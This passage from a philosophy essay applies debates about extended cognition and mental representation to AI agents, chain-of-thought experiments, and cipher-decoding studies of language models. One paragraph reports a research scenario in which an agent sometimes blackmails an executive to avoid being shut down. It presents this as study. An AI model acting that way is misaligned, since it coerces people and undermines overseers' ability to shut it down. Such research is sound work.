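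Clark also imagines Martians who can store pictures of text they have seen and read them later. He thinks we would count a stored picture as part of a Martian's memory even before she reads it, although the writing in it has its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa don't discuss the Martians, but they do discuss Clark's example of a person who imagines overlapping circles that stand for sets. The overlap has a conventional meaning on paper, and Clark thinks it has the same meaning in the imagination. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention may explain why anyone has such images, but not why the images represent what they do. Nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, yet no convention makes a mental image of a car represent cars. This is a good answer about the circles, but the Martians are a harder case for them, because a stored page is useful only to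 someone who reads it by the usual conventions.

Menary objects that Adams and Aizawa have no settled theory of how a state gets non-derived content, and no criteria for when something is a representation. He compares this to doing genetics without a model of genes. He also reports that they conceded in their 2010 reply to him that a thought and a spoken sentence can have the same content and differ only in how they got it. If so, he doesn't see why the way a state got its content should decide whether it is cognitive. Children learn numerals and methods of calculation at school and then use them in their heads. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene studies how people think with these conventional symbols, and Menary takes this to show that scientists don't respect the distinction between derived and non-derived content.

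Adams and Aizawa (2010), in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition*, defend their position against Clark and Menary. They could reply to Dehaene's research as they do about the circles: a brain state may be about a conventional numeral without getting its own content from a convention. They had already addressed the lack of a theory of non-derived content in 2001, arguing that philosophers disagree about what such content is, not about whether cognition involves it. They also argued that some content must be non-derived. Suppose that Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike interprets him. Ike's interpretation needs content too, and if that content depends on a third person, the same problem arises again.

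This is a fairly convincing argument that non-derived content exists, but it doesn't help us recognise such content in an unfamiliar system. We can do without the theory for people, because hardly anyone doubts that their thoughts are about things, but we would need it to apply the condition to an AI system. Menary's objection therefore matters more for AI systems than for Otto.

### The second condition: kinds of process

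Adams and Aizawa also require cognition to consist of particular kinds of causal process. They argue that mature sciences group things by underlying causes rather than appearances. For example, Francis Bacon listed hot things to find what they had in common, including sunlight, damp hay, animals' insides and vinegar that stings the skin. These things share no underlying cause, and several different sciences now explain them.

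Adams and Aizawa think memory aids are a similar jumble. Human memory has its own regularities. For example, people remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and they group items into chunks. Notebooks, photo albums, address books and strings tied round fingers don't share these regularities, and nobody is likely to find interesting laws that cover people using all of them.

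It follows that behaving like a thinker isn't enough to be one. Adams and Aizawa deny that a machine like Block's, which finds its replies in a store of conversations, would be thinking. They say the same about chess computers, because grandmasters consider very few possible moves, while the most powerful programs of the time considered millions or billions.

Clark thinks it unwise to predict what regularities scientists will find. For example, the same mathematical patterns describe the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and avalanches in piles of sand. He adds that processes in the brain might turn out to be a jumble as well. Adams and Aizawa reply that a possible discovery isn't evidence. The brain may contain many kinds of process, but its biology limits how many, whereas people can make tools out of anything. But they had conceded in 2001 that even mature sciences have some categories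 that don't depend on mechanism, such as the oscillator in physics, which can be a pendulum, a hydrogen molecule or a pair of stars.

Piredda asks what the condition implies for animals. If an animal's memory held a different number of items from ours, we would still call it memory. Adams and Aizawa admit that cognitive scientists know too little about cognitive mechanisms to say much about how great a difference the condition allows.

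Adams and Aizawa don't think the skull matters in itself. Some spiders inject enzymes into their prey, so part of their digestion happens outside their bodies. Cognition could also have happened partly outside the body, and Adams and Aizawa claim only that, as far as we know, it doesn't.

### An agent that saves a door code

An AI agent is a language model that a program connects to tools for tasks such as searching the web, running commands or editing files. Suppose a user tells an agent that the storeroom code is 4712. The agent adds "storeroom code: 4712" to a notes file, and the session ends. The network's weights haven't changed and the computer discards the activations, so the network keeps no record of the code. A week later, someone asks the agent to let a courier into the storeroom. The agent reads the file and sends 4712 to the lock. But if somebody has changed the line to 4721,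 the agent sends 4721 and the door stays shut.

Whether the file resembles Otto's notebook depends on how the developers set up the agent. The file meets Clark's conditions fairly well if the program loads the notes at the start of every session and the agent relies on them without checking. It meets them less well if the agent has to look for the file and sometimes answers that it doesn't know the code without looking. Clark and Chalmers make the same point about a person who answers "I don't know" without consulting his records. A document that the agent finds on the web is more like the guidebook, since a well-designed agent shouldn't automatically trust what it retrieves.

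The edited file is a harder case because the agent never accepted the new number. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had added to his notebook, but don't give a definite answer.

Adams and Aizawa would deny that the file is part of the agent's cognition, because "storeroom" and "4712" mean what they do by convention. They might also deny that the agent has any cognition for the file to extend. They imagine a computer that runs the same program as the human mind and multiplies 347 by 957 in the same steps as a person. They say that even this computer would lack cognition unless its states met the conditions for non-derived content.

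We can explain why the agent sent 4721 without settling any of this. The edit changed the file but not the weights or the request, so the change in the file explains the change in the digits, just as the ink does for Otto's twin. The file doesn't explain why the agent sent the digits to a lock instead of, say, dialling them as a phone number. For that we need the request, the available tools and the way training has shaped the network.

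The line in the file gets its content from a public language. The user could read it as easily as the agent, and 4721 is a mistake by anyone's standard because it doesn't open the door. If the agent instead used a private shorthand that no person ever read, what the shorthand stood for would depend mainly on how the agent used it in later sessions, as in Bechtel's account of representation. Clark suggests that the marks in Otto's notebook might get non-derived content in a similar way, through their role in guiding what Otto does.

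Because the code is in the file, the network doesn't have to store it between sessions. But the agent still has to read the file, and the digits can affect its output only through the network's activations. If every activation were the same for both versions of the file, the next-token probabilities would be the same too. So some inner state has to vary with the digits, at least while the agent is using them.

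A researcher could look for this state by recording activations while the agent reads the edited file, then inserting them into a run where it reads the original. If the agent then sent 4721, she would have found a state that carries the code. Bechtel would call this state a stand-in for the digits, provided that later parts of the network use it because it varies with those digits. An induction head that copies digits forward would be enough, and nothing in it would need to stand for the storeroom or the door.

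An engineer who finds the door shut also has a practical reason to distinguish the file from the agent that reads it. The file may have been wrong, or the agent may have miscopied a correct file. Only the first fault requires editing the file.

### Does written reasoning drive the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and what they have written becomes part of their input. This text is nearly always available to the model, so it meets Clark's first and third conditions even better than a file does. If the text determines the answer, we could explain much of what the model does by quoting it. But the text may have little effect if the model has already reached an answer internally. Researchers test whether the text affects the answer by changing or removing it.

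In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. These edits changed the answer much more often on some tasks than on others.

In 2025, Wenjie Ma and colleagues removed most of a model's written reasoning by inserting a ready-made statement that it had finished thinking, so that it went straight to writing its solution. With a limit of 700 tokens, the model solved 51.3% of the problems from a mathematics competition this way and 28.9% with its usual reasoning. But the limit favoured the shorter method, because it often cut off the usual reasoning before the end. The model could also still write out some steps in its solution. So the experiment shows that much of the usual text is dispensable, but not that the model can do without text altogether.

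Paul Bogdan and colleagues, also in 2025, measured how much single sentences in a model's solution to a mathematics problem affect its answer. They cut the solution just before a given sentence, let the model continue many times, and compared the answers it reached with and without that sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step usually affected the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

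In a related experiment, Uzay Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an agent sometimes blackmails an executive to avoid being shut down. Sentences in which the model mentioned its own survival had little effect on whether it blackmailed him, so an explanation based on those sentences would probably be wrong. When the researchers removed an important planning sentence, the model often wrote something similar again, but keeping that content out altogether had a large effect. Edits the researchers wrote had smaller and less stable effects than alternatives the model produced, so a small effect from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the text doesn't matter.

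Text can also help a model without its content being relevant. In 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to write out the steps of a search before giving a path through a maze. Other models, which they trained on steps that belonged to different mazes, solved mazes about as well and in some tests did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The text affected the network, but evidently not by describing the maze being solved. These were small models trained for one task, so the result may not apply to large language models.

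In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, from activations partway through the reasoning. On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before it was clear from the text. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions and up to 30% on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy.

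The text is often a cause of the answer when the problem is hard, and an explanation that leaves it out is then incomplete, whereas on easy problems an inner state often determines the answer before the text is written. The door code case is unusual because the answer changes to match the content of the edit exactly. This is better evidence that content matters than if the answer had only changed in some way.

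### Two arguments that carry over badly to AI

Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their content by convention. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can pick out yellow flags, but we can't agree on what the firing of certain neurons will mean because we can't pick out the right neurons. We work out what someone is thinking from what they say and do, and even then we don't know which of their brain states is the thought.

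Engineers can pick out every activation in a neural network, so they could agree that a high value in the 300th unit of the tenth layer means "surrender". This argument therefore can't rule out that the content of network states is conventional.

It doesn't follow that the content of a network's activations is conventional. The network would work the same way whatever engineers agreed its activations meant, and nobody makes such agreements about most of them anyway. Training sets up the states, and researchers try to find out afterwards what they do. Developers do decide by convention which number stands for which piece of text. Adams and Aizawa allow that people might one day have enough access to brain states to control some of their content, but they doubt it, and ask whether a mental image of Abraham Lincoln could mean George Washington. The same doubt applies to a network. If engineers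 wanted the 300th unit to mean "surrender" in a way that affected what the network did, they would have to change the weights, and then the unit would get its content from how the network worked.

Adams and Aizawa's other argument is that DVD players, mobile phones, digital cameras, personal computers and other electronics process information differently from the brain. They say this difference is why the brain can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions while the devices can't, and why people need their brains to drive.

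Adams and Aizawa can no longer use machines' failures at conversation, face recognition and driving as evidence that devices process information differently from brains. Language models now hold long conversations, phones recognise their owners' faces in poor light, and Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver.

But success isn't evidence of similar processing either, as their own examples of the stored conversations and the chess computer show. The same goes for similar patterns of error. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that language models used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle, which resembles how people remember lists. Newer models find single facts in long texts much more reliably, but even if the pattern had persisted, its causes in a transformer might have been nothing like its causes in a brain. Adams and Aizawa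 point out that processes can share a structure and still differ in kind, as melting and evaporating do. To compare the processes, we would have to look inside the systems.

### What counts as cognitive and what explains behaviour

Adams and Aizawa devote a section of their 2008 book, also called *The Bounds of Cognition*, to anti-representationalism in dynamical systems research and mobile robotics. Their first condition implies that if Brooks's robots really have no states with non-derived content, they aren't thinking, no matter how well they avoid obstacles. A blog post, *Who's Afraid of Representation?*, raises the same challenge by asking in what sense beings without representations would be thinking. It also asks whether neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle aren't representations.

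This answer defends the claim that cognition involves representations, but it doesn't affect Brooks's engineering claim. If a robot can manage without a model of the room, that remains true whether or not we call the robot cognitive. A definition of cognition can't show that any particular behaviour requires representations, because the behaviour might come from a system that doesn't count as cognitive.

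The agent's notes have only derived content, so they aren't cognitive by Adams and Aizawa's condition, but what is written in them explains which code the agent sends. A state inside the network might also explain the agent's behaviour by standing in for the digits, even if it doesn't meet Adams and Aizawa's condition for thought.

Adams and Aizawa are willing to let each side have its own term rather than argue over the word "cognitive". They predict that only their notion will pick out something with its own laws. This prediction is about what general science we can expect, and it could be right even though a complete explanation of what Otto does on a given day has to mention his notebook.

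## Explaining AI systems from their behaviour and training

We can explain a system's behaviour by things present when it acts, such as activations, governor arms or notebooks. We can also explain it by the history that shaped the system, or look for regularities in the behaviour that let us predict it. The last two approaches don't require looking inside the system, and they may be enough for many practical questions about AI systems, such as when to trust them.

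### Predicting errors from the training task

Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later. Scrub jays, their relatives, depend much less on buried seeds and do worse in tests of spatial memory. We can explain this difference by the problem nutcrackers have to solve, without examining any bird's brain.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They infer that models trained to predict internet text should do better at tasks that are common in that text, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task.

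They tested this partly with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Shifting each letter back decodes any message, whether or not it is sensible.

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site as their probable messages. They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which produced sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words in these versions to make a third, still less probable set. With a shift of 13, GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

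Bayes' rule shows why probability might matter:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose the hidden message is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" If the model applied the cipher without error, P(input | output) would be zero for every other sentence, and the oddness of "owl" wouldn't matter. But suppose it applies the cipher imperfectly, so that the coded text favours "owl" over "own" by only 90 to 1, while "own" is 1,000 times more probable as the last word. The odds are then about 11 to 1 in favour of "own". GPT-4 answered "own" when McCoy and colleagues gave it this message. It also changed "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". On messages with a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

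The frequency of the task mattered too. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It also sorted words into alphabetical order much better than into reverse alphabetical order (80% against 32%), but sorted numbers almost equally well in either direction, and web text mentions both orders for numbers about equally often. Accuracy didn't follow frequency exactly, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common in the sample of web text.

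This explanation doesn't mention internal states. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model should behave roughly as if it calculated the two probabilities in Bayes' rule, not that it does calculate them. The explanation is compatible with internal representations but doesn't need them. Someone who examined GPT-4's activations might discover that it had a procedure for shifts of 3 and none for shifts of 2, but she would still need to look at the training data to find out why.

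### Reasoning models and changes to training

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1 did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1 also wrote much longer reasoning for some rare tasks than for the common ones, even where it was equally accurate on both.

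McCoy and colleagues conclude that we have to consider every kind of optimisation a system has been through. This seems right, but it makes the approach harder to refute. If an effect of probability persists, we can attribute it to next-word prediction, and if it disappears, we can attribute that to later training. To predict the result, we would need some idea of how strong each influence is.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a more direct sign of the old tendency. They gave DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, a message made of nonsense words to decode. It decoded the message correctly, but its output repeatedly included doubts about the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". This was a single message. The smaller model QwQ-32B produced the same doubts about many messages and often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.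 Models have since improved a great deal, and many can now run programs, which would decode sense and nonsense equally well.

Researchers can test an explanation from training more directly by changing the training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes such a test on a path-finding task. A network is given several paths that lead away from one starting point, and has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is difficult, since after that the network can follow the path it is on. In ordinary training the network is given the correct earlier steps whenever it predicts the next one, so it learns to follow paths but not to choose between them. In some cases the same architecture learned the task when researchers hid those earlier steps during training. This is good evidence that the training method, rather than the transformer architecture, caused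 the failure.

### The redescription fallacy

Saying that whatever a language model does is just next-token prediction commits the redescription fallacy again. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner originally used the term more broadly, for any argument that language models can't be good models of some cognitive capacity because they merely do statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. One could argue in the same way that brains can't reason because neurons merely exchange electrical and chemical signals.

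"Next-token prediction" is also too general to explain most of what we want to know. If a model continues "The batter" with "swung" in a baseball story and with "thickened" in a recipe, it has predicted the next token both times, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference. Grzankowski (2024) makes a similar point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, with examples from baseball and baking. On the other side, he quotes Murray Shanahan, who finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model hasn't seen before. We can agree with Shanahan and still want to know how the model solves them.

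*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) answers the same objection to an experiment in which models' confidence and the length of their explanations changed with the rarity of the failures they were responding to. The paper argues that saying the output comes from next-token prediction "explains a mechanism, not the finding". Even "mechanism" may be too generous, since "next-token prediction" doesn't identify any parts or what they do.

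McCoy and colleagues mostly avoid the fallacy. They claim that improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible, and they derive specific predictions from the statistics of the training text. In 2023, however, they set fine-tuning aside, reasoning that the prediction phase is much longer and probably matters more. The results for o1 suggest that later training can matter a great deal too.

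### When performance misleads

If a person decoded three quarters of the messages with a shift of 3, we would assume that she knew how to shift letters and could also manage a shift of 2. GPT-4's results show that this assumption is unsafe for a language model, because its performance on one version of the task was poor evidence of a general competence.

Failures can be misleading as well. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, decoded all 25 of Musawi and Lu's English messages with a shift of 3, but only 7 of 25 made of nonsense words. Musawi and Lu suspect that it had memorised the coded forms of common English words. Memorisation can't explain the seven successes, so GPT-4o could probably also decode letter by letter, but unreliably. It could also write a correct table of which letter replaced which, and the decoding programs it wrote on request always worked. Whether GPT-4o was competent at shift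 ciphers therefore depends on whether competence means knowing the rule or being able to apply it unaided.

Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that goes beyond simple memorisation. It holds that language models succeed by interpolation, so they handle cases sufficiently similar to their training examples and fail on others. But it is hard to say what counts as similar. A cipher that shifts letters by 2 follows a very similar rule to one that shifts them by 3, but the coded texts they produce are not very similar.

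Tracing an ability back to the training data has similar limits. As Millière and Buckner say, a model's ability to produce plausible chess moves is less mysterious if it has read thousands of chess games. But those games could have taught it the rules, or a stock of common positions, or something in between. They recommend careful behavioural experiments with new material, together with studies of the model's internal mechanisms.

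### Friedman and Duede's case for behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers have relied too much on looking inside models. They are interested in questions such as how to steer language models, when to trust them and what, if anything, we owe them. One way to approach these questions is to find out what a model believes, wants and intends. Researchers who take this approach often list what beliefs do, look for an internal state that does those things, and conclude that it is a belief.

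One such list, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, requires the states to be accurate where we would expect true beliefs, to cohere with one another, to work in the same way across topics, and to guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all these conditions without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, where accepting it means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. For example, a hiker who thinks rain is unlikely may still pack for the mountains on the assumption that it will rain, because getting wet there is dangerous, but she needn't accept that it will rain when deciding whether to water the garden. Acceptances vary with what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts.

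Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish statements that a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Acceptances would guide the model's output, occur across many topics and cohere to some extent, so the probe would probably group them with beliefs. To tell the two apart, Friedman and Duede would change the evidence and the stakes separately and see which affects what the model treats as true.

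This is a good objection to relying on a probe and a single set of labelled sentences, but not to examining a system's internals in general. A researcher could also vary the stakes and read the probe each time. Behaviour in a single context doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance either. Friedman and Duede allow that a suitable dataset might be possible, but point out that designing one would be a research project in itself.

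A similar problem arises about intention. Iwan Williams examined evidence that a model writing a rhyme represents the final word in advance. A model that has settled on "hat" may also write the line so that "cat" would fit, and Williams takes this to count against the kind of commitment an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people who have decided on a plan often keep a backup. Seeing what the model does when its first plan fails would make it easier to judge which description fits.

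Their proposal follows a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscience needs careful studies of behaviour to guide its studies of circuits. Someone who examined a single feather, for example, would be unlikely to discover that birds fly. A more detailed example concerns fish that sense objects in the dark by producing an electric field. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response with signals that affected the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals come mainly from other fish, while prey disturbs only a small part of the field. When they tried signals that affected a smaller area, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

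The fish example is a good argument for studying behaviour first, but the researchers eventually found a mechanism. Friedman and Duede don't want to abandon research on mechanisms, though they say it is not "the whole or even the largest part of the story".

They call their own method ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. It treats a conversation, broadly understood, as a language model's environment. Researchers would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They would record which tools the model uses as well as what it writes, because models' descriptions of their own actions are often misleading.

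In a 2025 experiment, for example, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and also gave them choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the question or read about it. Afterwards, their stated views and their choices had often shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result, and be more careful about relying on a model after a long conversation, without deciding whether models have beliefs.

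Peiqi Sui and colleagues found that made-up answers tend to read more like stories than accurate ones do. A user could therefore check story-like answers more carefully, without looking inside the model.

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a claim would almost certainly fail if it were false. Decoding nonsense words with an unusual shift is a much more severe test of whether a model can shift letters than decoding English with a shift of 3, which a model could pass if it had memorised enough coded words. Friedman and Duede accept that results from one context may not hold in another, and regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution.

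However, it isn't obvious which contexts matter most. In *But What Behavior?*, a reply to Krakauer and colleagues, Froemke (2026) argues that animals that adapt to many environments, such as rodents and humans, may have no definable natural behaviour. This is even more plausible for a language model, which people use to write letters, repair software and decode ciphers. Froemke suggests measuring outcomes instead, such as whether an animal survives and reproduces. Researchers could measure whether an AI system completes a task, but they would still have to choose the tasks.

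### The intentional stance

Friedman and Duede try to describe behaviour without assuming that models have beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs, but didn't think each one needed its own state inside the system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he discussed systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. When we take this intentional stance, we work out what the system should believe given its situation and want given its purpose, then predict that it will act rationally. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from its design or from the physics of its parts.

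In *True Believers*, Dennett compares two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess at well. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on interpretation. Dennett looks for a position between them, holding that a system really has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance, and that the patterns that make this possible are objective.

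He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when she orders some shares. But if they never thought of her as wanting to buy, they would miss that she could have placed the order by countless other movements with the same effect on the market. Describing what she wants groups these movements together in a way that describing the particles doesn't.

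Dennett's best example of belief without a matching inner state is a chess program. Another programmer said that the program thought it should get its queen out early, a description that would help an opponent predict its moves. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from how its processes worked together.

The same kind of description fits the agent with the edited notes file. From "It believes the storeroom code is 4721", we can predict that the agent will send 4721 to the lock, and we would predict the same if the code were in the prompt or if training had fixed it in the weights. If Dennett is right, an explanation may need content without needing an internal representation for each belief it mentions. The claim that explanations need content is therefore weaker than the claim that they need internal representations.

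Dennett uses the example of a lectern to answer the objection that the intentional stance applies to anything. We could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best place, but this gives us no predictions we didn't already have. The stance would work very well on Block's machine, though, which takes its replies from a store of conversations. So we can't infer from the stance's success how a system produces its behaviour.

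The intentional stance also depends on the system being fairly rational and consistent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models do have internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models' outputs are stable enough to explain as promoting goals. The stance clearly fails for GPT-4's results with ciphers. A rational agent that can shift letters by 1 and by 3 should be able to shift them by 2, but GPT-4 can't. To predict this, we have to consider how training shaped it. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, suggests that terms such as "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories. On that view, there may be no answer to what GPT-4 believed about shift ciphers.

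### Do behavioural patterns explain anything?

In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) complains that neuroscientists often use the same term for what they want to explain and for what explains it, as in the circular claim that we remember because we have memory and have memory because we remember. Behaviour-first explanations of AI systems run the same risk. Suppose a model reverses its answer after a long debate, and someone explains the reversal by saying that models tend to do this. The explanation is useful because it suggests that a new conversation might bring back the original answer, but it doesn't explain why models have this tendency.

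McCoy and colleagues avoid this circle by appealing to how often each cipher appears in web text, which researchers can count without testing a model. But training affects what a model does now only through the weights it produced. Two models could make the same errors by different mechanisms, and a change to their activations might then correct one but not the other. We could not predict which from the training statistics alone.

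*Neuroscience of Behavior* similarly criticises behavioural models that ignore the brain for lacking explanatory depth, but adds that neural data from artificially simple conditions often fail to generalise. How much depth we need depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with an unusual cipher can manage with the accuracy figures and an explanation of why rare tasks are harder. An engineer who wants to correct the errors by altering the network's activations needs to know which states the decoding depends on.

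## The case that language models use internal representations

People in machine learning call almost any state between a network's input and output a representation, even though a state can affect the network's answers without standing for anything. The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that this usage turns the representational theory of mind into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman responds to this complaint by setting stricter conditions for counting as a representation, and argues that some states inside language models meet them.

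### Yetman's four conditions

Let S be a system, R a state of S, and z a feature of its surroundings or its input. On Yetman's account, R represents z if:

1. R carries information about z (information).
2. S can exploit that information (exploitability).
3. Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in relation to z (behaviour).
4. R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour (role).

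A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets because the layout of its lines matches theirs. A driver can exploit this information if she can use the map to choose her turns. If she could use it only to soak up spilled milk, the map would fail the exploitability condition, however accurate it was. The map meets the behaviour condition because it enables her to find her way from many starting points. It needn't guarantee that she will. To meet the role condition, the map must be among the causes of her turns. A map that stays in the glove compartment while she follows a friend's car doesn't meet it. By the same condition, the map doesn't represent the ink at the printing factory, because nothing she does depends on what the map indicates about the ink.

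Yetman claims only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient. A state that fails one of them might still be a representation, so a failed test wouldn't show that a model has no representations.

Yetman's reason for positing internal representations in the squirrel at the bird feeder also applies to language models. Representations unify robust behaviour that a lower-level account explains case by case. Suppose a network names legal moves in millions of board games. The activations that lead to a legal move differ from game to game, so an explanation that listed them would need a separate entry for each game. An explanation that says the network keeps track of the board and picks a move the board allows covers all the games. Yetman adds that unification isn't enough, because "what happens, happens" is the most unified explanation of anything.

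This argument supports the advantage reading of "requires". But the role condition is also a claim about what is inside the network, which researchers can test by altering the state.

### Other tests for representations

The philosopher Rosa Cao has a slightly stricter test. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes four things people mean by "representation": thoughts that a person can introspect, patterns of activity that vary with something, anything that carries information for a user, and schemes for mapping contents to physical states. Explanations of behaviour need the third kind. In another 2022 article, which Yetman quotes, Cao says that changing a representation should change behaviour in "intelligible ways relating to the putative content".

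If someone tears a page out of a driver's map and she gets lost, we learn that she was using the page. If someone instead swaps two street names on it and she makes exactly the wrong turn we would expect from the swap, we also learn what she was using it for. Yetman's exploitability condition includes a similar idea, but he counts a state as playing a role if removing it makes the relevant behaviour worse.

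Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks when a network knows a rule that nobody wrote into it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may behave as if it followed the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats, and equally as if it followed the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Its answers conform to both rules, so conformity can't explain them. At the other extreme, an expert system retrieves a rule that a programmer stored as an explicit statement. Budding argues that language models can have something in between, which the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge in 1990. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule contains a causal structure that guides its behaviour as the rule describes, but no statement of the rule. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge.

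*What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding's doctoral thesis, adopts Cao's account of representation and proposes using precise interventions to find common causes of a model's answers. One of her examples is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If it had stored a separate answer to every question about the tower, changing one answer would not have changed the others. That one change altered several answers consistently suggests that they have a common cause inside the network. Budding considers the evidence that language models have tacit knowledge convincing but preliminary.

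Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. Two roughly match Yetman's conditions of information and role. The others are that the states support familiar patterns of reasoning, that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, and that a process of selection produced them. As an example of mirroring, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that activations in Llama 2 models are arranged so that a simple probe can recover the locations of cities and the dates of events. Goldstein and Levinstein, like Millière and Buckner, think that training can serve as a selection process in place of evolution, although changes to weights, unlike mutations, aren't random.

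Cao's test has four conditions and Goldstein and Levinstein's has five, but Cao's is more useful for judging a particular experiment because it specifies what should happen when researchers change the state being tested. Goldstein and Levinstein take their evidence for different conditions from different models, so they don't show that any single state meets all five. They also accept that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them.

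### Could a language model be a look-up table?

The main rival explanation is that a language model retrieves stored answers, as Block's imaginary machine does. Yetman points out that a lookup table can reproduce any function with a finite number of inputs, however the original system computes it. So good answers alone can't rule out this explanation.

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences from their training data according to how likely they are to combine. Yetman thinks this description has two possible meanings. It may describe only the task of producing probable text, which leaves open how the model does it. Or it may mean that the model draws at random from a table of stored sequences, which would be an alternative to explanations that posit representations. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing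 the world could be a means of predicting text. For instance, a model continuing a physics textbook would probably do better if some of its states tracked the physics.

A complete table is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs with only 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴. Most of these are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ inputs. A model with a trillion weights would have one weight for every hundred million of them. Ten trillion tokens of training text could contain at most one in ten million.

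The realistic rival is therefore partial memory with interpolation, in which a model handles new inputs by their resemblance to stored ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one version, in which a language model is an enormous n-gram model. An n-gram model counts, for example, how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" in its training text. If a sequence does not appear in that text, the model has no count for it and needs another method, such as using the counts for a shorter sequence.

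Beckmann and Queloz's evidence against this view includes networks that, like the one for modular addition, memorise first and generalise later. Measures of these networks' complexity rise during memorisation and fall as the networks begin to generalise. A growing list of answers should get more complex, so the fall suggests that the network has replaced the list with something more compact.

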